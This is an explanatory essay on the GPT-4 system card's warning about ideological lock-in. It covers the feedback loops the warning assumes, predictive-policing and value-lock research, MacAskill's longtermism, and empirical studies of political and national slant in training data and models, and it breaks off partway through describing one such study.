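# Ideological lock-in by large language models: the GPT-4 system card's warning and the argument behind it

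## What the GPT-4 system card said

Ideological lock-in by large language models is a hypothesised process in which widely consulted AI systems entrench a set of beliefs and values so firmly that later generations can no longer challenge or improve it. The *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI published in March 2023 alongside its model GPT-4, contains a two-sentence warning about this process.

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next and adding one. Developers often train such a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well across a very large body of Internet text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's text came from publicly available and licensed data, the vast majority of which ended in September 2021. OpenAI withheld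 further details of the dataset, citing competition and safety, so outsiders cannot check which views the text contains or in what proportions.

The later stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human trainers write sample answers for the model to imitate, then rank several of the model's own answers from best to worst. OpenAI uses those rankings to train a separate reward model that predicts the average rater's preference, and then trains GPT-4 to give answers that the reward model scores highly. When raters disagree on a moral or political question, the reward model still gives each answer a single score, and a minority's preference counts only to the extent that it changes that score.

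A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards. The GPT-4 system card covers use policies, access controls and monitoring as well as the model itself. It compares GPT-4-early, an early version with few safeguards, to GPT-4-launch, the version OpenAI released.

### The warning, clause by clause

The warning appears in section 2.4 of the card, which covers harms of representation (demeaning portrayals of groups), allocation (unfair distribution of opportunities) and quality of service (products that work worse for some people than for others). OpenAI opened the section by stating that both versions of GPT-4 "continue to reinforce social biases and worldviews". A worldview is a connected set of factual beliefs and values used to interpret events, and it becomes an ideology when it concerns how society should be ordered. OpenAI believed this reinforcement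 was already happening, which explains why it wrote of an "even greater potential" to come.

OpenAI attached two conditions to the warning. One is wide adoption in "domains central to knowledge discovery and learning". The relevant places are schools, laboratories and search engines. Wide use elsewhere would not meet the condition. A model that drafted advertising copy for every firm in the world, for example, would have little effect on how people find things out.

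The other condition is that "use data influences the world it is trained on". OpenAI did not explain this phrase, which could mean two things. The developer may train directly on the conversations it collects, or people may write and act under the influence of a model's answers, and somebody may then use their writing to train the next model. A developer can choose to stop training on conversations but has much less control over what the public writes. In either case the feedback is slow, because GPT-4 "does not learn from its experience", as OpenAI put it, and use can affect a model only when someone trains it further or trains a successor. OpenAI introduced both conditions with "as" rather than "if", which suggests that it regarded them as already under way.

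The system card describes the risk in increasingly strong terms. AI systems may "reinforce" views, as any textbook or newspaper does. They may also "cement them or lock them in" while "foreclosing future contestation, reflection, and improvement". Contestation is open challenge to a prevailing belief, with a real chance of changing it. Reflection is people reconsidering their own convictions, which they can do without an opponent. Improvement is what one hopes to get from both, and a society that had lost all three would have no way to discover that it was wrong.

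The warning covers "truths and untruths" as well as ideologies and worldviews. In a footnote to its later section on disinformation, OpenAI referred readers back to this passage and reserved the word "disinformation" for content intended to mislead. The warning therefore applies even when nobody intends to deceive, and even when the favoured beliefs are true. Locking in true beliefs is still a problem because nobody at the time can be certain which accepted beliefs are true. A language model trained on the printed text of 1850 would have absorbed a broad consensus against votes for women and presented it as confidently as the boiling point of water.

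A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-4 System Card by OpenAI*, shows how hard it is to sort the cases. One user endorsed the warning from experience, reporting that GPT had refused to entertain the idea that the Internet began as a surveillance project. He took this for a "hardened specific viewpoint". He may have been right, but a model that rejected a weakly supported historical thesis would look the same to someone who believed the thesis.

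In the second sentence of the warning, OpenAI moved from saying that AI systems have the potential to do all this to saying that we should expect it "in the absence of anticipatory work" on how to govern them, distribute their benefits fairly and share access fairly. It offered no further evidence for the stronger claim. The three tasks come almost word for word from *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published the month before. The essay lists them as topics for a global conversation about AI that is generally smarter than humans, and doesn't mention ideology or lock-in. OpenAI therefore borrowed its remedy from a different problem, and it only partly suits this one. Governance could plainly affect which views a model's output favours. Fair access could add to the danger if it means that more people use the same model, because OpenAI named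 adoption as a condition of the danger. It could also reduce the danger if it means that more people can alter models and build their own, which would spread out control over their output. Altman argued in the essay that broad access would decentralise power and bring in new ideas.

OpenAI cited four works for the first sentence of the warning. Three are on bias in search engines, police data and language models, and the fourth is a book on the long-term future by the philosopher William MacAskill. OpenAI cited only Altman's essay for the second sentence.

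### The steps of the argument

Set out in order, the warning needs five things to happen:

1. A model favours some views over others in its answers.
2. Many people receive the same answer, or nearly the same, to a given question.
3. The answers change what those people believe.
4. Later models learn from what those people write or prefer, so that the favoured views return with more support than before.
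5. The result becomes hard to reverse, and in the end impossible.

Without the fourth step there could still be a good deal of influence, but it would be influence in one direction, and a developer who trained the next model differently could undo much of it. Learning from users' writing is what turns influence into a feedback loop. (A company or government that set a model's views on purpose could do without the loop, since it could simply set them again each time.)

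*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes a similar feedback loop in a hypothetical case where search engines and writing tools favor dominant viewpoints, and the material people then produce and circulate becomes training data. Writing tools matter here because they influence what people say as well as what they read. A person might leave a suggested phrase in a letter without believing it, and the phrase would still count as human text.

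### What OpenAI offered in support

No test in the card measures lock-in. OpenAI built its quantitative evaluations around breaches of its content policy, such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, and estimated how likely the model was to produce each kind of text when prompted for it. It also measured how often the model made things up. These evaluations score the model's answers. Measuring the chain above would have required following users over time, or training a second model on text that the first had influenced, and OpenAI reported neither. The card does contain scattered observations, some of them many pages from the warning, that bear on individual steps in the chain.

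The most striking evidence on whether the model favours some views is that some versions "tended to hedge" when testers asked whether women should be allowed to vote. OpenAI counted this as a fault because needless hedging can deepen demeaning stereotypes, but it gave no transcript and did not report how often the hedging occurred. A few paragraphs later, the system card warns of the opposite problem, that a model may treat open questions as settled. A developer who corrects the hedging has to decide for every user which questions are settled. Leaving the hedging in would not make the model neutral, because being non-committal about a settled question also favours some views.

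In a second example, GPT-4-early was asked who the people getting married were. It proposed several sentences in factual, personal and formal styles, and the couple in each were Lisa and Mark. OpenAI presented this as a bias about sexuality and the norms of marriage, and noted that the prompt was innocent. GPT-4-launch replied that it could not provide information about individuals, so it avoided the assumption only by not answering. OpenAI cautioned that refusals can give a false sense of assurance. Not everybody accepted that developers should correct such assumptions. In *OpenAI's GPT-4 Safety Goals*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, a critic asked that any plan to reduce "heteronormativity" also count the costs of "cultural imperialism". The critic has a point, whatever one thinks of the example, because a correction that reaches all users at once is as uniform an influence as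 the bias it replaces.

We can't tell from either observation how common the behaviour was. OpenAI said it had "cherry picked" the card's examples to illustrate kinds of harm, and that one example could not show the range of ways a problem might appear.

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model for faults, a practice known as red teaming. It acknowledged that these experts typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries and tended to have advanced education or industry experience, and that this had probably affected how they "probed politics, values, and the default behavior of the model". Most of the pretraining data was in English, as was most of the data for RLHF and related training, and OpenAI had designed its safeguards and measurements mostly in English and from a US-centric point of view. Testers are least likely to notice a slant they share with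 the training text, so there is reason to think that they missed some biases, but little reason to think that they reported any that didn't exist.

OpenAI also noted that models may repeat back the answer a user seems to prefer, which researchers call sycophancy. This complicates the first step of the argument, because a model that agreed with everyone would reinforce many worldviews at once, and it is not obvious how any one of them would prevail.

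The second step in the argument is that many people receive the same answer. ChatGPT shows one response to each query, and OpenAI wrote that when responses vary little, the model can "entrench existing players and firms". Its example was the question of the best bagel place in New York, to which GPT-4 has a single answer at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, so the example shows the extreme case. The example is about bakeries, but the same mechanism could also apply to beliefs. OpenAI described a more serious case in finance. If several banks rely on GPT-4 to think about risks in the economy, they may unintentionally make correlated decisions, creating a risk to the whole financial system that did not exist when each bank made its own mistakes.

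OpenAI had only indirect evidence on whether a model's answers change beliefs. It cited studies in which political appeals written by GPT-3, an earlier model, were nearly as effective as appeals written by people, and inferred that persuasive models could partly shape what society believes. That passage concerns propagandists, however, while the warning is about ordinary questions and answers. The discussion of overreliance, OpenAI's term for excessive trust in and dependence on the model, is more relevant. OpenAI wrote that as errors become harder to spot and general trust in the model grows, users become "less likely to challenge or verify" what they read, and may lose skills they no longer practise. Some of its early studies suggested that a cautious tone makes this worse, because users come to trust a model that appears to know its limits. If so, the usual remedy of adding caveats may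 not protect contestation very well.

OpenAI described some of the ways it used data from users to train its models. Its main dataset for teaching GPT-4 when to refuse consisted of prompts from its live products, used with users' consent. It trained the reward models partly on answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false. GPT-4 also graded answers during its own training by applying rules that people had written, a shorter loop that did not involve the public. So a direct route from use to training existed in 2023. OpenAI used it to improve refusals and factual accuracy, and reported no check on whether the data also passed on moral or political views.

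### Entrenchment and lock-in

The card contains no evidence for the last step, only similar words for effects that last very different lengths of time. OpenAI used "entrench" for the bagel shops; "locked" for the training data's cutoff date, after which the model knows little of the world; and "lock in" for ideologies that future generations cannot challenge. A cutoff limits what one model knows, and a successor with later data removes the problem. A bakery that GPT-4 never names loses some customers, but neighbours, reviewers and rival products can still send people there.

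A belief or value is entrenched when it becomes harder, but still possible, to displace. It is locked in when it is so entrenched that it persists indefinitely, whatever new evidence or argument appears. OpenAI's phrase "cement them or lock them in" doesn't distinguish between the two, but only lock-in would completely foreclose contestation, as the warning describes.

Influence, entrenchment and lock-in require different evidence. If an experiment found that people's opinions shifted after a conversation with a model and were still shifted a year later, that would be good evidence of influence, some evidence of entrenchment, and almost none of lock-in. A view is locked in only if the ordinary means of correction also fail, including new models trained on different text, competing developers, and dissenters who can still find an audience. Nobody can observe an indefinite future, so the case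 for lock-in has to rest on whether those means are weakening. A belief can also last a long time without being locked in. The belief that the Earth orbits the Sun has lasted for centuries and will probably last for many more, but astronomers would give it up if the observations went against it.

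## The two bodies of work the warning draws on

OpenAI put all four citations at the end of the warning's first sentence and did not explain which part each one supports. The cited works come from two traditions that rarely cite each other. Three of them, on search engines, police data and language models, study how data and the software built on it perpetuate existing inequalities. The fourth, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is moral philosophy about the very long run.

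Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) states its thesis in its subtitle, *How Search Engines Reinforce Racism*. OpenAI also uses the verb "reinforce" for what GPT-4 does to social biases and worldviews. Search is the nearest precedent for a chatbot, because very large numbers of people take their questions to one company's product. The precedent is imperfect because a page of search results usually links to several publishers, and a reader who distrusts the top one can open the next, whereas a chatbot normally composes a single answer.

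### A police record that confirms itself

The fullest account of a feedback loop in the four works is about predictive policing, software that uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examines what happens to these forecasts when the police were breaking the law while they compiled the records.

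Data-mining researchers use "dirty data" to mean entries that are missing, wrong or inconsistently formatted. Richardson and colleagues widened the term to cover data that comes from corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, such as the record of an arrest based on planted evidence. Such an entry may look clean, because it has a date, a place and a charge like any other, and nothing in the file shows the misconduct behind it.

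The loop starts when police decide where to look. Officers who concentrate on one neighbourhood make more arrests there, which makes it look more criminal in the record, while the crimes they neglect leave little trace. Richardson and colleagues cite estimates that about 49% of businesses and 25% of households have been victims of white-collar crime, compared with a prevalence of 1.06% for violent crime. Yet police departments and predictive systems have traditionally concentrated on violence, theft and disorder in the street.

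People then decide what to record. In New York, more than a hundred retired police captains and more senior officers told researchers that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the statistics. Some went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, which kept the count of serious crimes low. Other officers planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses. The records therefore left out real crimes and included false ones, so no single correction factor would fix them.

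Misconduct that adds false entries to police records can also keep true ones out, because it discourages the public from reporting crimes. The US Department of Justice concluded that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had discriminated against Latino residents and created a "wall of distrust", which made victims and witnesses less willing to come forward.

The software learns from this record, and its forecasts send officers back to places they have already been. The officers find crime there, partly because they are looking for it, and their new reports appear to confirm the forecasts.

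Whether the bias grows depends on how the department uses the forecast. Suppose that two districts have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 recorded offences in one and 40 in the other. If the department divides its patrols in proportion to the record, and officers record offences in proportion to the time they spend in each district, the next hundred recorded offences will also split 60 to 40. The bias persists but does not grow. If the department instead sends every patrol to the district with the higher count, the next hundred recorded offences all come from there and the total becomes 160 to 40. The record then looks like strong evidence of a difference that does not exist. Mathematical research cited by Richardson and colleagues has found runaway loops of this sort, in which police keep returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the actual crime rate. Under either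 rule, more data does not correct the bias, because all of it comes from where officers patrolled.

Data that does not depend on patrols could break the loop, and companies that sell these systems have tried to use it. PredPol left out drug offences and traffic citations, where officers have the most discretion. HunchLab preferred to use calls from the public for minor offences. Richardson and colleagues replied that officers also use discretion in deciding what counts as a crime, and that callers have prejudices too. The US National Academies, however, had described racial bias in such calls as an open question. Jeffrey Brantingham, a researcher who defends predictive policing, argued that people should try to detect and correct the biases before rejecting police data outright.

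The answer depends on whether anyone has an independent measure for correcting the record. The Los Angeles case suggests that errors can come to light, but slowly. The city's police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and nobody discovered this until 2015, when the department was already working with PredPol.

Richardson and colleagues observed only part of the loop. They identified thirteen American jurisdictions whose police had developed or used predictive systems while under investigation or court supervision for misconduct. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the system. In the other four, the evidence was inconclusive. Even where the data was available, the system may not have used it, and official secrecy usually prevented Richardson and colleagues from checking further.

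Chicago comes closest to a complete case. From 2012 its police used versions of a Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. Most of the variables came from arrests, which do not require a finding of guilt. The data the city released in 2017 covered 398,684 people. More than a third of them had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, yet almost 70% of that group had a high risk score. The list did not reduce gun violence, but when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluated an early version, it found that in the following year people on the list were 50% more likely than matched people off it to have at least one "contact card", the form an officer fills in after a street stop.

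The evidence for the last link is weaker. RAND found that being on the list affected arrests, which were among the list's inputs, but that the additional contacts had no direct effect on arrests. Richardson and colleagues did not measure how much new arrests changed later scores.

In New Orleans, a system built by the data-mining firm Palantir identified the city's victims and perpetrators of violent crime as overwhelmingly young, African American and male. The police had a documented history of unlawfully targeting the same population. Richardson and colleagues took this match as a sign that the data was contaminated, but conceded that it could have other explanations. Biased and accurate records can produce the same forecast, so the forecast alone isn't enough to tell which kind of record was used.

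Richardson and colleagues' point about reform comes closest to lock-in. A court can order a police force to give up an unlawful practice, but they observed that such orders are made with little or no thought for the data the practice has left behind. Arrests recorded by an officer who retired years ago may still influence where patrols go. The Maricopa sheriff's office also shared its records with neighbouring forces through a regional platform, so a city could import a bias that its own officers had never had. As remedies, Richardson and colleagues asked for independent audits and for ways for the public to learn about these systems, assess them and reject them. People outside the loop could still stop it in New Orleans, where it was entrenched, and the city ended its contract in 2018 after a public backlash over its secrecy.

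### Value-lock

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, applied the concern about data to language models two years before GPT-4. They argued that even a very large collection of web text does not necessarily represent humanity in general, as developers seemed to them to assume it must, because the range of people represented narrows at every stage. Younger people and people in developed countries are more likely to be online. Harassment and poor moderation make large sites less welcoming to some groups, who then write less there. Programs that gather pages by following links are less likely to find blogs that few others link to, including some where older people discuss age discrimination. Developers then filter the pages they have gathered. One large collection leaves out every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. This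 removes pornography, but also pages by gay and transgender people who use some of the same words about themselves.

A larger sample drawn this way has the same slant as a small one. Bender and colleagues also noted a feedback loop that occurs even without a language model. The people who feel welcome on a site add more text and develop the site to suit their own outlook, which further reduces the weight of other people's views.

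Bender and colleagues also described a risk they called value-lock, in which technology built on a language model holds older and less inclusive understandings in place while a social movement is trying to change how people talk. Movements do this because new words can draw attention to things that the old ones hid. Their example is the Black Lives Matter movement. As it grew, Wikipedia's volunteers covered shootings of Black people more fully and wrote the articles sooner after the event. They also created or updated articles on earlier incidents as they wrote about new ones, which connected separate events into one account. A model trained on Wikipedia before these edits would have learned about a few unconnected deaths.

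Bender and colleagues thought that retraining a model often enough to keep it current would probably cost too much, even for large corporations. Further training on selected text is cheaper and might help, but somebody would have to choose the text well and test whether the model had picked up the new understanding. The cost argument can go out of date because it depends on prices and on how often companies choose to train. Their other argument, about media coverage, is more durable. News media often cover violent or dramatic events rather than peaceful protest, and a movement that gets little coverage leaves little text for any model to learn from, however recent the training data.

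Checking the model for bias does not fully solve this, because the checker has to know in advance which groups and which kinds of unfairness to look for. Bender and colleagues found that most of the audits they reviewed started from categories protected by US law and could miss groups outside them. They therefore recommended that developers plan and pay for documenting training text, collect no more than they can document, and actively seek out communities with little presence online.

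Despite the similar wording, value-lock is a narrower problem than the one OpenAI describes with "lock them in". Value-lock occurs when a model falls behind a changing society, as editors rewrite articles and movements win arguments, whereas OpenAI warns that models could hold society itself back. The first problem could lead to the second if people relied so heavily on an outdated model that they stopped producing new understandings or hearing of them. That is a claim about how people respond to models, and Bender and colleagues offered the Wikipedia case as evidence that society changes, not that a model had slowed the change.

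### Value lock-in

MacAskill uses almost the same phrase, "value lock-in", for something far larger, an event that makes a single system of values persist for an extremely long time. His book defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. He argues that future people count morally as much as people alive today, that there may be a great many of them, and that what we do now may affect how well their lives go. He thinks we can help them by preventing extinction and permanent collapse, or by changing the course of civilisation so that life is better while it lasts. Lock-in matters for how good life is because a civilisation could survive for a very long time with terrible values.

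MacAskill holds that people can change their values, that accident partly determines which values win, and that the winners may last a long time. If history could run again, the dominant values might be very different from ours. One of his examples is the abolition of slavery. He suggests that neither moral progress nor economies' declining need for slavery may have made abolition inevitable.

If better values win partly by luck, as the example suggests, a lock-in would preserve whatever values happened to prevail when it occurred, including any mistakes as serious as the acceptance of slavery. A bad lock-in could hardly last if better values always won in the end. But the example is limited evidence, because it is a single successful campaign and nobody can rerun history to see how often similar ones would have failed.

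The abolition of slavery also shows that a value system can end after lasting for a very long time, so a future one that never ended would need some new cause. MacAskill thinks advances in technology could provide it, above all artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Whether AGI could really make values permanent is a separate question. His definition doesn't require a language model, and a chatbot that repeats popular opinions is very different from the systems he has in mind.

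### Where the two traditions meet

Some AI researchers had begun to connect these concerns before OpenAI wrote the system card. Laura Weidinger and colleagues included the worry about value-lock in a general catalogue of risks, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). They warned that a model trained on the language of one community at one time may keep the norms of that time in place. OpenAI cited this paper at the beginning of the section that contains the card's warning, for the claim that language models amplify biases, but did not cite it for the warning. Iason Gabriel, who worked on the catalogue, also wrote *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) with Vafa Ghazavi, about making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Its subtitle, *From Fairer Algorithms to AI Safety*, joins two subjects that researchers in the traditions OpenAI cited usually pursue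 separately.

Those traditions deal with very different time scales. Value-lock lasts until somebody retrains the model on better text, which may take months or years. A police record can do harm for as long as a department keeps using it. The British edition of MacAskill's book is subtitled *A Million-Year View*. OpenAI wrote only of "future" contestation, which is compatible with any of these time scales.

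The two bodies of work also differ on who causes the lock-in. In the police and web cases, it is mostly people doing ordinary work, such as an officer filling in a form, a volunteer moderating a forum, or an engineer writing a list of banned words. Few of them intend the overall result, though it regularly favours groups that already have power. MacAskill's definition refers to an event and doesn't specify who causes it or whether they intend to.

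Bender and colleagues are concerned with harm to particular people now living, whose own descriptions of themselves don't reach the model or its users, while MacAskill is concerned with everyone who comes later, because they lose the chance to find better values. If a model fixed in place the most inclusive understandings of 2021, it would meet Bender and colleagues' definition of value-lock only once society had moved beyond those understandings. MacAskill would have reason to object at once if the model's effect looked likely to last, since some of those understandings could be wrong in ways that nobody has noticed yet.

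This affects the choice of remedy. Bender and colleagues want developers to decide carefully what goes into a model and to include people whom the web leaves out. MacAskill recommends keeping options open and continuing to learn where we are very uncertain, as he thinks we are about AGI. He could reasonably worry that careful selection by a few companies gives them a good deal of control over which values spread. Bender and colleagues could reasonably object in turn that keeping options open, if it means leaving the training data alone, leaves the existing slant in place. They did at least acknowledge that no position is neutral. They pointed out that any definition of inappropriate sexual language will agree with some people's views and conflict with others'.

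The two traditions disagree about more than remedies. Timnit Gebru, one of the researchers behind *Stochastic Parrots*, and the philosopher Émile Torres have criticised longtermism itself. Reviewing MacAskill's book for Salon in 2022, Torres asked whose future he was talking about, and whether it included that of indigenous peoples, the world's Muslims and the global South. This is a serious objection, because a movement that claims to act for all future people could easily mistake its own values for theirs. A longtermist can reply that the principle of counting future people equally excludes nobody, and that MacAskill's fear of lock-in is a reason to stop any one group, longtermists included, from settling everyone's values. That reply is a better defence of the principle than of the people who apply it. OpenAI's warning does not depend on who is right, because even someone who cares about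 nobody beyond their own grandchildren would have reason to object if those grandchildren could no longer question what they were taught.

### What each work supports in OpenAI's sentence

Noble's thesis and the paper by Bender and colleagues best support the claim that AI systems may "reinforce" worldviews. In their introduction, Bender and colleagues warned of harmful ideologies "reinforced through interactions with synthetic language", which is close to OpenAI's wording. The clause about use data influencing the world it is trained on fits the police case, where forecasts help produce the records used for later forecasts. Bender and colleagues warned of a similar loop in language models, in which the generated text people circulate spreads stereotypes to its readers and to later models trained on it. For "lock them in", OpenAI could draw on both value-lock and value lock-in, but only the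 latter, MacAskill's version, lasts long enough to foreclose future "reflection, and improvement". Contestation is the one term with support from both traditions, because the social movements that Bender and colleagues describe contest a prevailing view.

Together, the four works suggest a path from biased data to permanent values, but none shows that a language model's answers change what people write, or that this writing then makes a later model favour the same views more strongly. The police study documents parts of a feedback loop, Bender and colleagues described one for language models without measuring it, and the argument for permanence depends on a technology that did not yet exist.

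The policing example may also make the loop look tighter than it would be for a language model. A police department largely controls its own record, and a crime that nobody reports and no officer sees will not appear in it. People who use a chatbot can still learn from parents, colleagues, newspapers and their own experience, and write down what they learn. The loop could become as tight only if the model produced or influenced a large share of what people publish, or if a developer gave the text it produced or influenced disproportionate weight in training.

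Retraining makes the two arguments even harder to combine. Bender and colleagues see training on recent text as part of the remedy for value-lock, because it lets a model catch up with society. In OpenAI's scenario, this training also passes on the previous model's influence, because some of the recent text will come from people who have been consulting that model. Retraining every month on recent text would therefore reduce value-lock but might strengthen the feedback loop. To get the benefit without the harm, a developer would need to know which new text reflects a real change of mind and which repeats an earlier model. Police departments have a similar problem when they try to tell whether a rise in recorded crime comes from more crime or more patrols.

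## How a model comes to favour some worldviews

A model's answers can have a slant even if nobody chose its views. The slant can come from the text available for training, the filters developers use to clean that text, the people who rate the model's answers, and the language in which a user asks a question. Researchers who have tried to measure these influences disagree about which matters most.

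### The text that exists

A language's share of the Internet depends only loosely on how many people speak it. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared the two for 7,613 languages, counting online material in sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little text in the sources developers use. Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and far more text than that number would suggest. Khanna and Li classify 27% of languages as "Invisible Giants", meaning that they are strong offline but nearly absent online. "Giants" is probably an exaggeration, because the boundaries were drawn at the median, and a language can be above the median without having millions of speakers.

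GPT-3 learned from text that was more than 93% English. For *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026), Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, who had access to the model in 2021, before OpenAI had done much to adjust its behaviour, asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. Some summaries changed the values in the original. They presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration. Simone de Beauvoir's feminist critique became dating advice, probably less because of American values than because of what people most often write online about men and women. The values in United Nations and UNESCO documents, which many countries had negotiated, changed less. The study was qualitative and used selected texts, so it shows that such changes happen but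 not how often.

The text available in a language is also a poor sample of its speakers' opinions where a government controls much of what people publish. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles and estimates their share of the web text that developers use. The share is substantial in several languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur. A developer who collected all the Uyghur text on the web would take in a great deal of official writing without having any opinion about it. The dataset also shows that, in English, Russian state media cover international affairs broadly, while Ukrainian state media concentrate on Ukraine. English web text therefore probably contains more official commentary from Russia than from Ukraine on a dispute between two other countries.

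Censorship also affects the text that survives it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language pages by topic because Russian law penalises people who publicly contradict the state on subjects such as LGBT rights. The paper argues that the surviving text is one-sided because of "legal suppression of the alternatives", not genuine agreement. If this is right, the number of pages that express a view is weak evidence of how many people hold it. Filtering by topic still requires somebody to decide which topics the state has distorted, so the filtered text also has a slant, though a considered one.

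### What filtering changes

Most filters select text for quality rather than politics. Bender and colleagues' example of a banned-word list doesn't show whether filtering also changes the balance between left and right. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured that balance in six datasets used to train three models that outsiders can inspect. They drew large samples of English documents, excluding code and mathematics, and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

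| Dataset | Use in training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Main pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | End of OLMo 3's pretraining, on more strictly filtered text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Sample conversations for OLMo 3 to imitate | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
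| DPO mix | Preferences between answers, for OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than 93% of the documents in every dataset were neutral, mostly because they were not about politics. The best comparison of looser and stricter filtering is between the two OLMo pretraining datasets. The more strictly filtered one contains less left-leaning and right-leaning text, but the ratio between the two is nearly the same. The stances expressed in the pretraining datasets were also similar on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, although different teams had assembled the datasets. Ordinary quality filters therefore do not seem to create the imbalance between left and right. They could still remove the text of whole communities, which a count of left-leaning and right-leaning documents would not detect.

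Using language models to label the data is awkward when the question is whether language models are slanted. Ceron and colleagues checked the labels against human judgements of American news articles. The labelling models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the imbalance may be larger than the table shows.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the data with those the trained models expressed. Across the eight issues the correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the models already showed it before any later training. This is good evidence that pretraining matters, though eight issues is a small sample. Because the datasets are so similar, the correlation also cannot show whether each model reflects its own data or all of them reflect something common to English web text. Testing this would require changing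 the data and retraining the model.

### What later training adds

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about attitudes to countries. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The base versions had received only pretraining, while the chat versions had also gone through post-training, the later stages that include RLHF or a similar method.

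Each model read short descriptions of conflicts between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the incursion was a mistake. The model then had to say which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which less justifiably. A model with a real preference should name different countries in the two answers. Bladon and Bent based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios where the answers usually differed in this way. They expressed each preference as log-odds, where zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

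The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15 towards China in English, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China during post-training, by 0.72 to 2.04. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, and the fourth, Yi, moved slightly away.

The result for Qwen is striking, but the general claim that models come to favour their makers' countries is less secure. If each model were equally likely to shift in either direction, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight. A test that also took account of the size of each shift gave stronger evidence (p = 0.032), but Qwen's shift was the largest. Qwen was also the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. GLM moved towards China only because its base version started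 well below neutral, and Bladon and Bent suspected that this version had already received some later training.

The paper's title attributes the slant to "the Humans", but comparing a model before and after post-training cannot separate the effect of the raters' opinions from that of their instructions or of the sample answers other people wrote. It also cannot show whether a company wanted the result. A slant could enter at this stage without any rater thinking about politics. In the sample conversations for OLMo 3, left-leaning texts outnumber right-leaning ones by more than six to one, and a model that imitates the conversations' helpful tone may also pick up their politics.

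A small group of English-speaking raters could also shift the answers people receive in other languages, such as Italian. OpenAI said that most of GPT-4's data for this stage was in English. When Weeber and colleagues (2026) trained a model on political preferences in English alone, its answers shifted almost equally in five European languages (reviewed by Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026, in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*).

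Ceron and colleagues and Bladon and Bent may both be right, since they studied different subjects, and a position on welfare spending may be easier to absorb from web text than a consistent preference for one country. Bladon and Bent acknowledged that a base model could have a latent preference that their multiple-choice test did not detect. That possibility is worth taking seriously because Johnson and colleagues found that GPT-3 altered the values in its summaries despite having had very little post-training. Pretraining may supply many conflicting associations, and post-training may determine which of them appear by default.

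A user cannot easily remove the slant by asking for a fair answer. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models neutral descriptions of historical events and conflicting national accounts of them. The models favoured particular countries' accounts, and simple instructions to avoid bias had only a limited effect.

### Differences between makers and languages

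Early studies tested which worldviews models favour by giving them opinion surveys designed for people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) found, in Bladon and Bent's summary, that the models' answers correlated with the demographic profile of groups over-represented in web text. *Towards measuring the representation of subjective global opinions in language models* (Durmus et al., 2023) took a more international approach, using questions from Pew's Global Attitudes survey and the World Values Survey. Both studies examined whose opinions a model's answers resemble, which is a better question than whether the model is biased because it doesn't require a definition of a neutral answer.

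Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) used descriptions of people instead of surveys in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, which *npj Artificial Intelligence* published in January 2026. Without mentioning opinions, they asked 19 models from 2024 to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as politicians, activists and judges, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked how positively the writer seemed to regard the person, on a five-point scale. They also tagged the people with political positions to see which causes a model's descriptions tended to favour.

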